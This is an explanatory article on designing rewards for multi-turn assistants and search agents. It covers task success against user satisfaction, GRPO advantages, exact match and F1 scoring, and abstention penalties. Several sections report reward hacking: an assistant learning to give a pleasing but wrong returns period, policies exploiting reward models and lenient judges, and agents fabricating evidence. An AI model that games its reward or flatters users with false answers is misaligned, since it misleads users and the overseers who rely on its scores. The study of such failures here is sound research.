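# Reward Design for Multi-Turn Assistants: Task Success in Information Retrieval and User Satisfaction at the End of a Conversation

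## How a conversation is turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning rates the result of a system's actions with a number, called the reward, and adjusts the system so that highly rated actions become more likely. Much of the early work was on games. *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a paper on training models through conversation, notes that the systems that learned Atari games and Go made long series of moves and often received only a win or a loss at the end. An assistant that helps someone over several messages is in a similar position, but a conversation has no built-in score, so someone has to choose what the reward measures. Two obvious candidates are whether the assistant found the information the user asked for and how satisfied the user is when the conversation ends.

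Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, describe a conversation in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the assistant's next reply. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, which in practice is the language model being trained. A turn is a single step, such as a message or a search that the assistant runs before it replies. An episode is one complete conversation, and a rollout is an episode that the policy generates during training. In a rollout, a second language model, called a user simulator, usually plays the user, because having real people talk to a half-trained assistant thousands of times would be too slow and expensive.

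The policy is trained to maximize the expected total reward over the whole episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the first reply and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the only score comes at the end, every term except the last is zero.

### Scoring a reply and scoring a conversation

Developers have commonly trained assistants by scoring one reply at a time. A rater reads the conversation so far and ranks possible next replies. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes models passive, since good scores on each reply need not add up to a good conversation. For example, when a user asks who won the football championship last year, a reply that names an American football team looks complete, while a clarifying question about which kind of football the user means looks like a delay. Only the next message or two would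 show which reply helped.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested this on short factual queries, many of them ambiguous. They trained models to ask clarifying questions and compared two ways of ranking the candidate questions. One used an existing reward model (a model that predicts how people would rate a reply) trained on over 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The other had a simulated user answer the question and the assistant give a final answer, then ranked the question by whether that answer was the one the user wanted.

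On 1,960 test queries, with Llama 3 as the base model, ranking by outcome led to an F1 of 36.5. (F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it found.) Ranking by the single-turn reward model led to 30.9, slightly below the model's 31.5 before either kind of ranking. With Llama 2, the single-turn ranking did help, though less than ranking by outcome. All of these versions asked a question every time, so the comparison tests how well each ranking picks which question to ask, and judging a question on its own was a poor guide to that. A version that could also answer directly needed fewer turns, 1.57 on average instead of 2, but scored only 29.1.

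CollabLLM gives each reply the score that the whole conversation is expected to reach from that point, which it estimates by simulating the next few turns. The conversation's score is the sum of task success, a penalty for length and a rating of interactivity from a model judge, which is a language model that grades text. In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was code that also converted everything to lower case and dropped common words, which the user had not requested. The other was a clarifying reply that asked which tool to use and how to handle errors. A judge that rated only the helpfulness of the single reply scored the code higher. An immediate check of task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the clarifying reply contained no solution. With two or three simulated turns added, the clarifying reply scored much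 higher than the code.

In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, Wu and colleagues report that the model they had trained this way raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. The model also learned to ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the base model, but it answered only 72% of the unambiguous ones directly, down from 90%. The interactivity rating in the reward may partly explain the unnecessary questions.

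Data for judging whole conversations is scarce. *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for longer dialogues, observes that the widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the last turn. These datasets therefore give a reward model few examples in which the quality of a conversation depends on an early turn.

### Two scores for the same question

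Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant how long he has to return headphones he bought in a sale. Assistant A checks the shop's returns page, which allows 14 days, and answers "14 days". The customer had hoped for longer and rates the conversation 2 out of 5. Assistant B, asked the same question, answers "30 days, no problem" and gets 5 out of 5. A month later, the customer who believed B tries to return the headphones and learns that the return period ended two weeks ago.

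A retrieval-success reward, which checks the answer against the returns page (for example, by exact match or word overlap), gives A a 1 and B a 0. A satisfaction reward, taken from a survey at the end of the conversation, scores B higher. Both measurements are accurate. The customer was satisfied when he filled in the survey, and he had no way of knowing that B's answer was wrong. The retrieval score also has a limitation, since it gives a curt "14 days" the same 1 as a reply that also explains how to start the return.

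Task success and user satisfaction are both outcome rewards, each a single score for how the episode ended. A turn-level reward scores one step within the episode, such as opening the returns page. Outcome rewards are simple to state but can be hard to learn from, especially when they are sparse, that is, zero almost everywhere. If the policy finds the page in only one rollout out of a hundred, the other ninety-nine all score zero. Wan and colleagues describe a related problem in personalised conversation, where a score at the end gives little indication of which early messages helped. They add a turn-level reward whenever an exchange improves the model's estimate of what kind of user it is talking to. Satisfaction ratings are less sparse than a pass-or-fail score on a hard task, because every customer who fills in the survey gives a number from 1 to 5, but they also arrive only at the end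 of the conversation.

### From a score to a change in the model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training on rewards means shifting those probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a widely used way to do so, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The policy attempts the same task several times, each attempt receives a reward r, and the procedure works out how far that reward lies from the average of the group:

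A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the group-relative advantage. The update makes a rollout's tokens more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate the expected reward. Using the group average instead requires less computation. Other terms limit the size of each update and keep the policy close to a reference model.

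If one of five rollouts of the headphones question gives the correct answer, the retrieval rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.64 once and 0.04 four times, which average 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2.0 and each of the others gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared distances by five. Some software divides by four instead, which gives about +1.79 and −0.45. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.

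The same five conversations can also be scored by satisfaction. If the one with the correct answer gets a 2 and the other four each get a 5, the mean is 4.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2.

| Reply | Rollouts | Retrieval reward | Advantage | Satisfaction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14 days" | 1 | 1 | +2.0 | 2 | −2.0 |
| "30 days, no problem" | 4 | 0 | −0.5 | 5 | +0.5 |

Every advantage changes sign. The size of the gap between the ratings also has no effect. If the correct answer had earned a 4 instead of a 2, its advantage would still be −2.0, because dividing by the standard deviation puts any group with only two distinct scores on the same scale. A slight preference for the pleasant answer therefore changes the policy as much as a strong one.

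For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update from one task points from the failed attempts towards the successful ones. Its strength is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G for k successes in G attempts. This is 0.4 in the example and at most 0.5, when the group is evenly split. It is zero when all attempts succeed or all fail, so such a group produces no update. If the policy solves a task 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight will have the same result in about two groups out of three. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight.

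The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that, as a side effect, the division makes advantages larger when nearly all attempts at a question agree. If only one of five attempts succeeds, it gets +2.0, whereas if three succeed, each gets about +0.8. Some variants of the method leave out the division for this reason.

With an outcome reward, the whole rollout shares one advantage. *One Model, All Roles* describes this for an earlier system, MemAgent, which applies the advantage from the final score to every previous turn and to every token in each turn. If the successful headphones rollout had opened with a pointless question about the colour of the headphones, that question would also have received +2.0. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve the credit.

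### Checkable answers and human feedback

When training uses checkable answers, a fixed rule compares the model's answer with a reference or runs its code against tests, and the result is the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used both rule-based rewards and learned reward models. The company trained one model, R1-Zero, only on rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them easy to exploit in large-scale training. It used them for general requests, where no rule can determine whether a reply is good, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700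 steps of its final training stage, because more steps could lead to the same exploitation. A rule can check whether an assistant gave the correct length for a return window, but a model has to predict satisfaction when the customer hasn't left a rating.

### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. The shop wants customers who have the right information and are reasonably content with the service, and neither of its two scores measures that. Reward hacking, or gaming the reward, means raising the score without achieving what the designer meant it to measure. It doesn't require intent. Assistant B's "30 days" may have begun as an ordinary mistake, but if the mistake earns higher survey scores, training makes the assistant repeat it regularly.

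Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward. They show that across all possible policies, including those that choose at random, this can hold only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Practically every useful reward is therefore hackable by this definition, but the result doesn't establish how likely a given training run is to go wrong.

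*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a situation closer to practice, in which a proxy correlates with the true reward at first, but optimising it can break the correlation and leave the policy worse than before training. In the shop, high ratings may at first come mostly from customers who got a correct and friendly answer. Once training leads the policy to give generous wrong answers that are rated at least as highly, the ratings stay high but no longer indicate accuracy. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts this among the method's fundamental problems, because strongly optimising an imperfect proxy tends to damage the goal it stands for.

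Training on conversations instead of single replies does not remove reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an experiment with simulated users in which the reward for each conversation was the average of a reward model's scores for the individual replies. The policy exploited some of the same patterns as in single-turn training, such as stacking several questions in one message and framing questions as a list of options. The experiment does not show whether the same would happen with a single score for the whole conversation.

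## Scoring a retrieved answer as a success or a failure

A retrieval-success reward comes from a short program that finds the model's answer in a rollout, compares it with a reference answer and returns a number. Scoring was easy in the headphones example because the returns page gave a single figure and the assistant repeated it. Other questions are harder to score. For example, a correct answer may be worded differently from the reference, or the reference may be out of date.

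### The Search-R1 recipe

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard version of the procedure. The prompt tells the model to reason first, write any search query between two search markers and write its final answer between two answer markers. When the model completes a query, the program pauses it, sends the query to a search engine and inserts the top three passages into the text. The model then continues, so it can read the first results before it writes a second query, which matters for questions that combine several facts. The rollout ends when the model gives an answer or reaches the maximum number of actions. If it produces neither a query nor an answer, the program adds a line telling it to rethink and lets it try again.

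The program then extracts the text between the answer markers, normalises it (for instance by lowercasing it and removing punctuation) and compares it with the reference. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, with no separate reward for the searches. Jin and colleagues gave no reward for correct formatting, because their models already followed the format. Like DeepSeek, they avoided learned reward models, partly because these require extra computation.

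Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on two sets of questions and tested on those two and five others, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the source. The best 7-billion-parameter model gave an exactly matching answer to 43.1% of the questions on average. An untrained model of the same size that received the results of a single search reached 30.4%, and one trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine reached 27.6%. The model searched more often as training went on, although only the final answer earned a reward.

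The 43.1% came from proximal policy optimization (PPO), which predates GRPO and needs a second network. GRPO reached only 35.0% with the same starting model and reward. With a version of the model that already followed instructions, GRPO did slightly better, scoring 39.6% against PPO's 38.5%. GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed when training continued long enough.

A rollout in this recipe mixes the model's own tokens with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. An ordinary update would make every token of a successful rollout more likely, including the passages. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, point out that this would train the policy to predict text it did not generate. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, leaving them out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces.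 The model still reads the passages. Without the mask, average exact match fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

*R1-Searcher* (2025) gives much the same reason for masking, namely that documents are observations from the environment, which the model isn't supposed to generate. This may not be the whole explanation, because in *SSRL* (2025) the model wrote its own "search results" from memory, and masking them still improved its performance.

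### Exact match and token F1

Exact match is 1 if the normalised answer is identical to any of the reference answers, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. (The tokens here are whole words, not the word pieces that a language model writes.) Precision is the share of the words in the answer that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the words in the reference that also appear in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

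F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question has several reference answers, the program takes the highest F1 among them.

Suppose the reference is "Pagan dynasty", the name of a ruling house in medieval Burma, and the model answers "the Pagan Kingdom dynasty". Normalisation often follows SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and lowercases the text and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". That leaves "pagan dynasty" and "pagan kingdom dynasty", which differ, so exact match is 0. Two of the three words in the answer appear in the reference, so precision is 2/3, and both words of the reference appear in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 2/3 × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. If the program had kept "the", precision would have been 2/4 and F1 about 0.67, so the choice of normalisation changes the reward.

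F1 looks more sensible than exact match here, but it only counts shared words, regardless of which ones matter. "Not the Pagan dynasty" also scores 0.8. In the headphones example, "30 days" shares one of its two words with "14 days" and scores 0.5, although the question asked for the number. Partial credit may still help a weak model that almost never produces an exact match. Experiments that trained models on each reward have had mixed results.

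Cover exact match, which *R1-Searcher* uses for evaluation, is a more lenient string comparison that gives a 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer. It accepts "It was the Pagan dynasty" but still rejects "the Pagan Kingdom dynasty", because "Kingdom" comes between "Pagan" and "dynasty". It would also accept "14 days or 30 days". The choice of measure affects the scores. For an untrained model with 0.8 billion parameters, Jayadas and colleagues report an average of 0.092 on exact match, 0.123 on token F1 and 0.146 on a cover match.

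### Aliases and paraphrases

A list of reference answers can include aliases, such as "NYC" for "New York City", but nobody can list every acceptable wording. The main alternative is a model judge, which uses the question and the reference to classify the assistant's answer as correct or incorrect.

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches with human judgement. Eight language models answered questions about passages of text, and two of the researchers marked 1,288 of the answers as correct or incorrect. The correlation with their marks was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for token F1, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the three model judges it ranged from 0.65 to 0.85, and the largest judge scored highest. The judges did well on numbers and dates but less well on job titles. They showed no tendency to favour answers from their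 own model.

The low figure for exact match partly reflects how the models formatted their answers. In the marked sample, one model never matched a reference exactly, often because it wrote "93.5%" instead of "93.5", or "38 years" instead of just the number. On one set of questions, exact match put a model's accuracy at 7.1%, while a judge put it at 89.0%. These models weren't trained to match the references. A model trained with exact match as its reward has an incentive to learn the expected format, so the gap should be smaller in a system like Search-R1.

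String matching can also look better in a benchmark than it is as a reward. *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, found that measures of string overlap correlated above 0.85 with human judgement when used to compare whole systems on text questions. Averaging over many answers evens out individual mistakes. For single answers, model judges consistently correlated best with human judgement, at around 0.6 to 0.8. In training, each rollout gets its own reward, so the accuracy of single scores matters more.

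Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers, and model judges by accepting wrong ones (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, 2025). If a checker rejects a correct answer because of its wording, the update makes that wording less likely, which does little harm, but it also discourages the searches that led to the answer. When a judge accepts a wrong answer, the update makes that answer more likely, and the policy may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

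Some systems combine rules with a model judge. *SearchArt* (2026) first applies rules such as exact match and numeric comparison. If these are inconclusive, for instance because the answer uses an alias or is in another language, a model judge gives a score between 0 and 1. The paper on noisy rewards does something similar for mathematics, using a small model to recheck answers that the rule rejected. This reduces calls to the judge, but the judge still has to score the doubtful answers, including all the wrong ones, so a lenient judge can still reward wrong answers.

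For short and unambiguous answers, a judge may be unnecessary. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) argues that string matching takes almost no compute and that text can't pass it just by sounding plausible. The paper applies this to names that appear in the model's reasoning, but the argument also applies to a final answer that is a single name or date.

### Answers that change over time

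If the shop extends its returns period from 14 to 30 days and nobody updates the reference, a model that reads the current page and answers "30 days" gets a 0, while a model that answers "14 days" from memory gets a 1. A model judge doesn't solve this, because it compares the answer with the same outdated reference.

Search-R1 avoids part of the problem by using a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which cannot change during training. Pages on the live web can. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which trains a model to search with both text and images, retrieves current web pages and stores the results for reuse. The pages can be newer than the reference answers, and the stored copies can become outdated.

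If the answer to a question changes over time, a trainer can put a date in the question ("What was the returns period in March 2025?"), or give the reference answer an expiry date and recheck it after that date. Removing all such questions is simpler, but then the model is never trained to look for recent information, which is one of the main reasons to give it a search engine.

### Correct answers without evidence

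Exact match scores only the final answer. A model that answers from memory that the returns period is 14 days, without opening the page, gets the same reward as a model that checked. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) argues that this teaches search agents to rely on memory as a shortcut, even when that memory is wrong.

This method has the model state whether it is answering from retrieved passages or from memory. For each query, the program retrieves passages and separately asks the model the same query without showing it the rest of the rollout. The model sees both results before naming its source. It is rewarded for a correct answer and gets a bonus if the answer agrees with the source it named. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average exact match was 41.4%, against 38.6% for the best earlier method. A model judge found fabricated evidence in about 4% of cases, compared with 16% for Search-R1.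 The method changes both what the model sees and what it is rewarded for, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the bonus. The model is also still allowed to answer from memory, as long as it names memory as the source.

### Finding the right document

Another option is to define success as finding the evidence. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, first examined how models trained only on exact match searched. In 23.4% of its rollouts, a 3-billion-parameter model didn't search, repeated a query or sent an invalid one. It answered correctly in 19.8% of these rollouts and 52.0% of the others. Poor searching may not explain the whole difference, because a hard question could lead to both a poor search and a wrong answer.

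Wang and colleagues then trained the model in two stages. In the first, the reward was 1 if any reference answer appeared in the retrieved text, regardless of what the model answered. This improved the answers too at first, but after about 50 steps exact match dropped abruptly while the searches kept improving, which suggests that the model was learning to collect passages instead of answering the question well. The researchers therefore ended the first stage before the drop and used exact match as the reward in the second. The resulting model averaged 36.3% on exact match, compared with 33.6% for training on exact match alone and 35.0% for a single stage that weighted the two rewards equally.

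A reward for finding the evidence also relies on string matching, so it can count an irrelevant page as a success. "14 days" might appear on a page about delivery times, and if the answer to a question is "no", almost any page would count because it contains that word. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists two stricter versions. AutoRefine checks whether the reference answer appears in the notes that the model extracts from the passages. R-Search has a model answer the question from the collected evidence and scores that answer by F1.

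The shop would probably want both the correct period and the returns page to support it. Multiplying the two scores would give a 1 only when both are right, but would also make the reward sparser.

### Long answers and rubrics

Some questions have several correct answers, such as "Which countries border Austria?" A judge can mark each item in the model's list, and a program can then calculate precision, recall and F1 over items instead of words. *ListQA* (2026) tested this on about 200 questions. People and a model judge both marked 3,313 items from three models' lists and agreed on 92.8% of them. The F1 scores based on the human marks and those based on the judge's marks had a correlation of 0.965. The judge's scores were slightly lower, so if anything it was a little too strict.

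No complete list of correct items exists for scoring a long report. If a customer asks which of three pairs of headphones would suit a noisy office, two good reports may recommend different pairs. A rubric replaces the reference answer with a list of criteria, each worth some points, and a model judge decides which ones the report meets. The rubric might give 3 points for comparing how well each pair blocks noise, 2 for giving correct current prices, 2 for explaining the main trade-off and 1 for covering battery life. A report that meets every criterion except the noise comparison gets 5 of the 8 points, a reward of 0.625.

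A rubric gives partial credit for content, which word overlap can't do, but the reward depends heavily on who wrote the criteria and what they left out. A report that meets every criterion but adds three invented test results still gets full marks unless the rubric also deducts points for unsupported claims. Longer reports also have an advantage, because extra material can satisfy another criterion and rarely lowers the score. Checking claims against the cited pages would help catch invented results, but it turns one grading decision into dozens, each of which could be wrong.

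### Rewarding "I could not find it"

Under exact match, "I could not find it" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. A model that is unsure therefore has nothing to lose by guessing. To change this, a trainer can give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the size of the penalty. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

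p − λ(1 − p)

This is greater than 0, the reward for abstaining, when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Guessing pays when the chance of being right exceeds | Expected reward for a guess with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

The right penalty λ depends on how much harm a mistake does. A customer who misses the returns deadline because of a wrong answer is worse off than one who has to look up the policy himself, so the shop might set λ well above 1.

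The same threshold holds under GRPO, where abstaining gets a positive advantage when the share of correct answers among the rollouts that attempted an answer is below λ/(1 + λ). Suppose that of five rollouts, one is correct, two are wrong and two abstain. With λ = 0, the advantages are +2.0 for the correct answer and −0.5 for the other four rollouts, as in the headphones example, so the update discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly. With λ = 1, the mean reward is −0.2, and the advantages are about +1.6 for the correct answer, +0.3 for abstaining and −1.1 for a wrong answer.

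A high penalty can also stop learning altogether. Early in training, when the model is usually wrong, it may learn to abstain every time. Every rollout in a group then earns the same reward, so the model gets no update that would lead it to try answering again.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, tested a different solution, rewarding abstention when it is the right response. They split mathematics and programming problems into pieces and had the user reveal one piece per turn. Models often attempt a full solution before they have all the information, and then fail to recover from their early assumptions. In most training conversations the model eventually received every piece, and a correct final answer earned 1. In about 10% the researchers withheld some pieces, and the model earned 1 only if its last message contained the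 word "Abstain". Wrong answers earned 0. Training began with complete problems and moved on to conversations with two to five pieces as the model's average reward rose.

The researchers measured how much of its accuracy a model kept when information arrived in pieces instead of all at once, and used GPT-4o to judge how often the model recognised that a problem was still unsolvable. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the share of accuracy kept rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the abstention rate on unsolvable problems rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Training the same model to imitate a stronger one left the share of accuracy kept almost unchanged, at 62.7%, and raised the abstention rate only to 49.0%. Accuracy with information in pieces also rose from 46.1% to 63.2% on database queries, which were not part of the training.

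Li and colleagues then varied the share of unsolvable conversations while training a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Share of unsolvable conversations in training | Accuracy kept when information arrives in pieces | Abstention on unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
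| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

When training included no unsolvable conversations, the model abstained less often than before training, as expected when guessing isn't penalized. Making 10% of the conversations unsolvable was enough to reverse this, and it also improved accuracy. At 50%, the model abstained on nearly everything, which Li and colleagues attribute to abstaining being much easier to learn than solving the problems.

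Suppose a fraction m of conversations are unsolvable and the model can't tell which ones. Always abstaining then earns an average reward of m, while always answering earns (1 − m)p, where p is the fraction of solvable problems the model solves. At m = 0.1, answering is better if the model solves more than about 11% of the solvable problems. At m = 0.4, it has to solve more than about 67% of them, and at m = 0.5, answering can never do better than abstaining.

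The experiment covers mathematics and code, and Li and colleagues leave factual questions to future work. They also knew which problems were unsolvable, because they had withheld necessary information themselves. A trainer of search agents could do the same by removing the returns page from the index and then asking about the headphones. That works only if no other page in the index gives the answer, which is easy to check for one shop's website and much harder for the whole web.

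## Pass-or-fail scores and partial credit in training

Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a question if every rollout gets the same reward. This happens often with exact match, which gives 0 to almost-right answers, completely wrong answers and rollouts that never reach an answer. Token F1 gives some of these rollouts different rewards. Two controlled studies from 2026 compared exact match and F1 as training rewards and reached opposite conclusions.

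### Groups with identical scores

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability p and makes G independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G, so the share of groups in which every rollout scores the same is

(1 − p)^G + p^G

If each of five independent attempts passes with probability p = 0.05, the probability that all five get the same score is 0.95⁵ + 0.05⁵, or about 77%. With p = 0.3, it is 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17%.

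| Success rate p | 5 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 77% | 66% | 44% |
| 30% | 17% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 59% | 43% | 19% |

When success is rare, larger groups reduce the share of uniform groups only slowly. Going from 5 to 16 attempts more than triples the compute per question, and at a 5% success rate 44% of the groups are still uniform. The formula also applies only when all questions are equally hard. With a mixture of easy and hard questions, more groups are uniform at the same average success rate. If a policy always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 30%, but every group is uniform.

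When every response in a group gets the same score, the standard deviation is 0 and the formula for the advantage is undefined. Standard GRPO software then sets the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, but the term that keeps the policy close to the reference model still applies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined this with 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either in all of 512 attempts or in none. The reference-model term dominated the update, so training on these problems kept the policy close to the reference model without improving it.

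Uniform groups are common in long searches. *FALCA* (2026) reports that they made up about 66% of groups in the training of one search agent, partly because rollouts that run out of time or space all get the same score. For mathematical reasoning, *AAPO* (2025) found that the share of zero advantages rose late in training at every group size tested, as one would expect when a model learns to solve more problems on every attempt. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and a model's relative performance at different points in training. But a weaker model also fails more problems, so the correlation doesn't show that the uniform groups hurt its performance.

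One remedy, called DAPO, discards uniform groups and draws new questions to fill the batch. It discards the groups only after the model has generated the rollouts, so they still use compute. *Selective Rollout* (2026) contrasts this with GRESO, which uses results from earlier passes through the data to predict which questions will give uniform groups and skips those questions. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes a third method, which keeps the uniform groups and assigns them positive advantages if all rollouts succeeded and negative advantages if all failed.

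Training on a group with mixed scores can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked documents needed to answer 3,321 of its 9,000 training questions. The model still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. Every rollout was correct on 831 of them, and the other 866 had mixed scores. In those 866 groups, the reward probably favoured lucky guesses and remembered facts over good searching. Training with the incomplete Wikipedia gave exact-match scores 2 to 6 points lower than training with a completed one. Removing the affected questions from the training data nearly eliminated the difference.

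### How partial credit changes the update

Suppose the reference answer is again "Pagan dynasty", none of five rollouts matches it exactly, and two never finish. The table compares exact match, token F1 and a version of F1 with a format floor, which gives a reward of 0.1 to a wrong answer that shares no words with the reference but is in the required format.

| How the rollout ends | Exact match | Advantage | F1 | Advantage | F1 with floor | Advantage |
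|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the Pagan Kingdom dynasty" | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +1.6 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| "the Konbaung dynasty" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.7 | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| "Burma" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| No answer (two rollouts) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.9 |

Exact match produces no update here. F1 makes the nearly correct answer more likely, but it also rewards "the Konbaung dynasty", which is the wrong dynasty and gets credit only for the word "dynasty". F1 gives "Burma" and an unfinished rollout the same score, while the floor separates them slightly.

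The floor has a much larger effect when no answer shares a word with the reference. If two rollouts give wrong answers in the right format and three don't finish, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. After division by the standard deviation, the finished rollouts get advantages of +1.2 and the others −0.8. The advantages would be the same under exact match if two of the five answers were correct and earned a full point each. In such a group, the whole update comes from the 0.1 floor and teaches the model only to finish in the right format.

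### A small model trained with three rewards

Jayadas and colleagues, most of them at Leiden University, compared these three rewards in an experiment published in September 2026. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, using GRPO with five rollouts per question. The training questions came from MuSiQue, and each requires combining two to four facts. The researchers used the same model, data, prompt and search engine for every reward, and trained with each reward three times, using different random seeds for the question order and rollout sampling.

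They tested the models on 51,713 questions from seven datasets, six of which they had not used in training. Their computing budget allowed 180 training steps for the first seed, 230 for the second and 312 for the third. To compare equal amounts of training, they used the best version of each model saved by step 180.

| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
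| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

All nine trained models scored far above the untrained score of 0.092, but training on exact match gave the lowest exact-match score with every seed. It also gave the lowest averages on token F1 and on the more lenient cover match. The floor made little difference to accuracy, raising it with two seeds and lowering it with the third.

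If the choice of reward had no effect, each of the three rewards would be equally likely to come last with a given seed, and the chance of exact match coming last with all three seeds would be (1/3)³ = 1/27, or about 0.037. This is the lowest probability the test can give with three seeds. It applies only if the researchers had singled out exact match beforehand. They had chosen it as the standard reward to test, but had not registered a prediction that it would do worst, and the floor had seemed the weakest option in their own pilot with a smaller model. They therefore also give 2/27 (0.074) for a two-sided test and 3/27 (0.111) for the chance that any one of the three rewards comes last every time.

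The test doesn't account for how the researchers chose the saved versions. Each score in the table is the best of many, picked on the same questions as the final comparison. This inflates all the scores, possibly some more than others. Jayadas and colleagues consider only one gap clearly larger than this effect, the 6.9 points between exact match and plain F1 with seed 44.

Exact match may also just be slow to start. In the longest run, seed 44, its score rose from 0.249 at the 180-step limit to 0.318 by step 310, slightly above F1 with the floor (0.309) but below plain F1 (0.352). The study covers only one model and one training dataset, and a group size above five might have helped exact match as much as partial credit did.

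Jayadas and colleagues suggest that exact match did worse because too many groups were uniform. They did not record the spread of rewards within each group, but we can roughly estimate the share of uniform groups from their success rates. Early in training, the model matched the reference in under 5% of rollouts, which gives a share of at least 78% under the formula above. Even at the later peak of 20 to 22%, the share would be around 30%. Exact match also produced the smallest updates with every seed, as we would expect if they are right, although other differences between the rewards could have caused that too.

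Much of the gap in accuracy came from rollouts that ended without a usable answer. On the four datasets that require several facts, this happened in 22.8% of rollouts for the models trained on exact match, 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among rollouts that finished, after two searches, the exact-match models were the most accurate, at 38.6% against 37.8% and 34.1%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models that finished less often may have finished mainly the easier questions.

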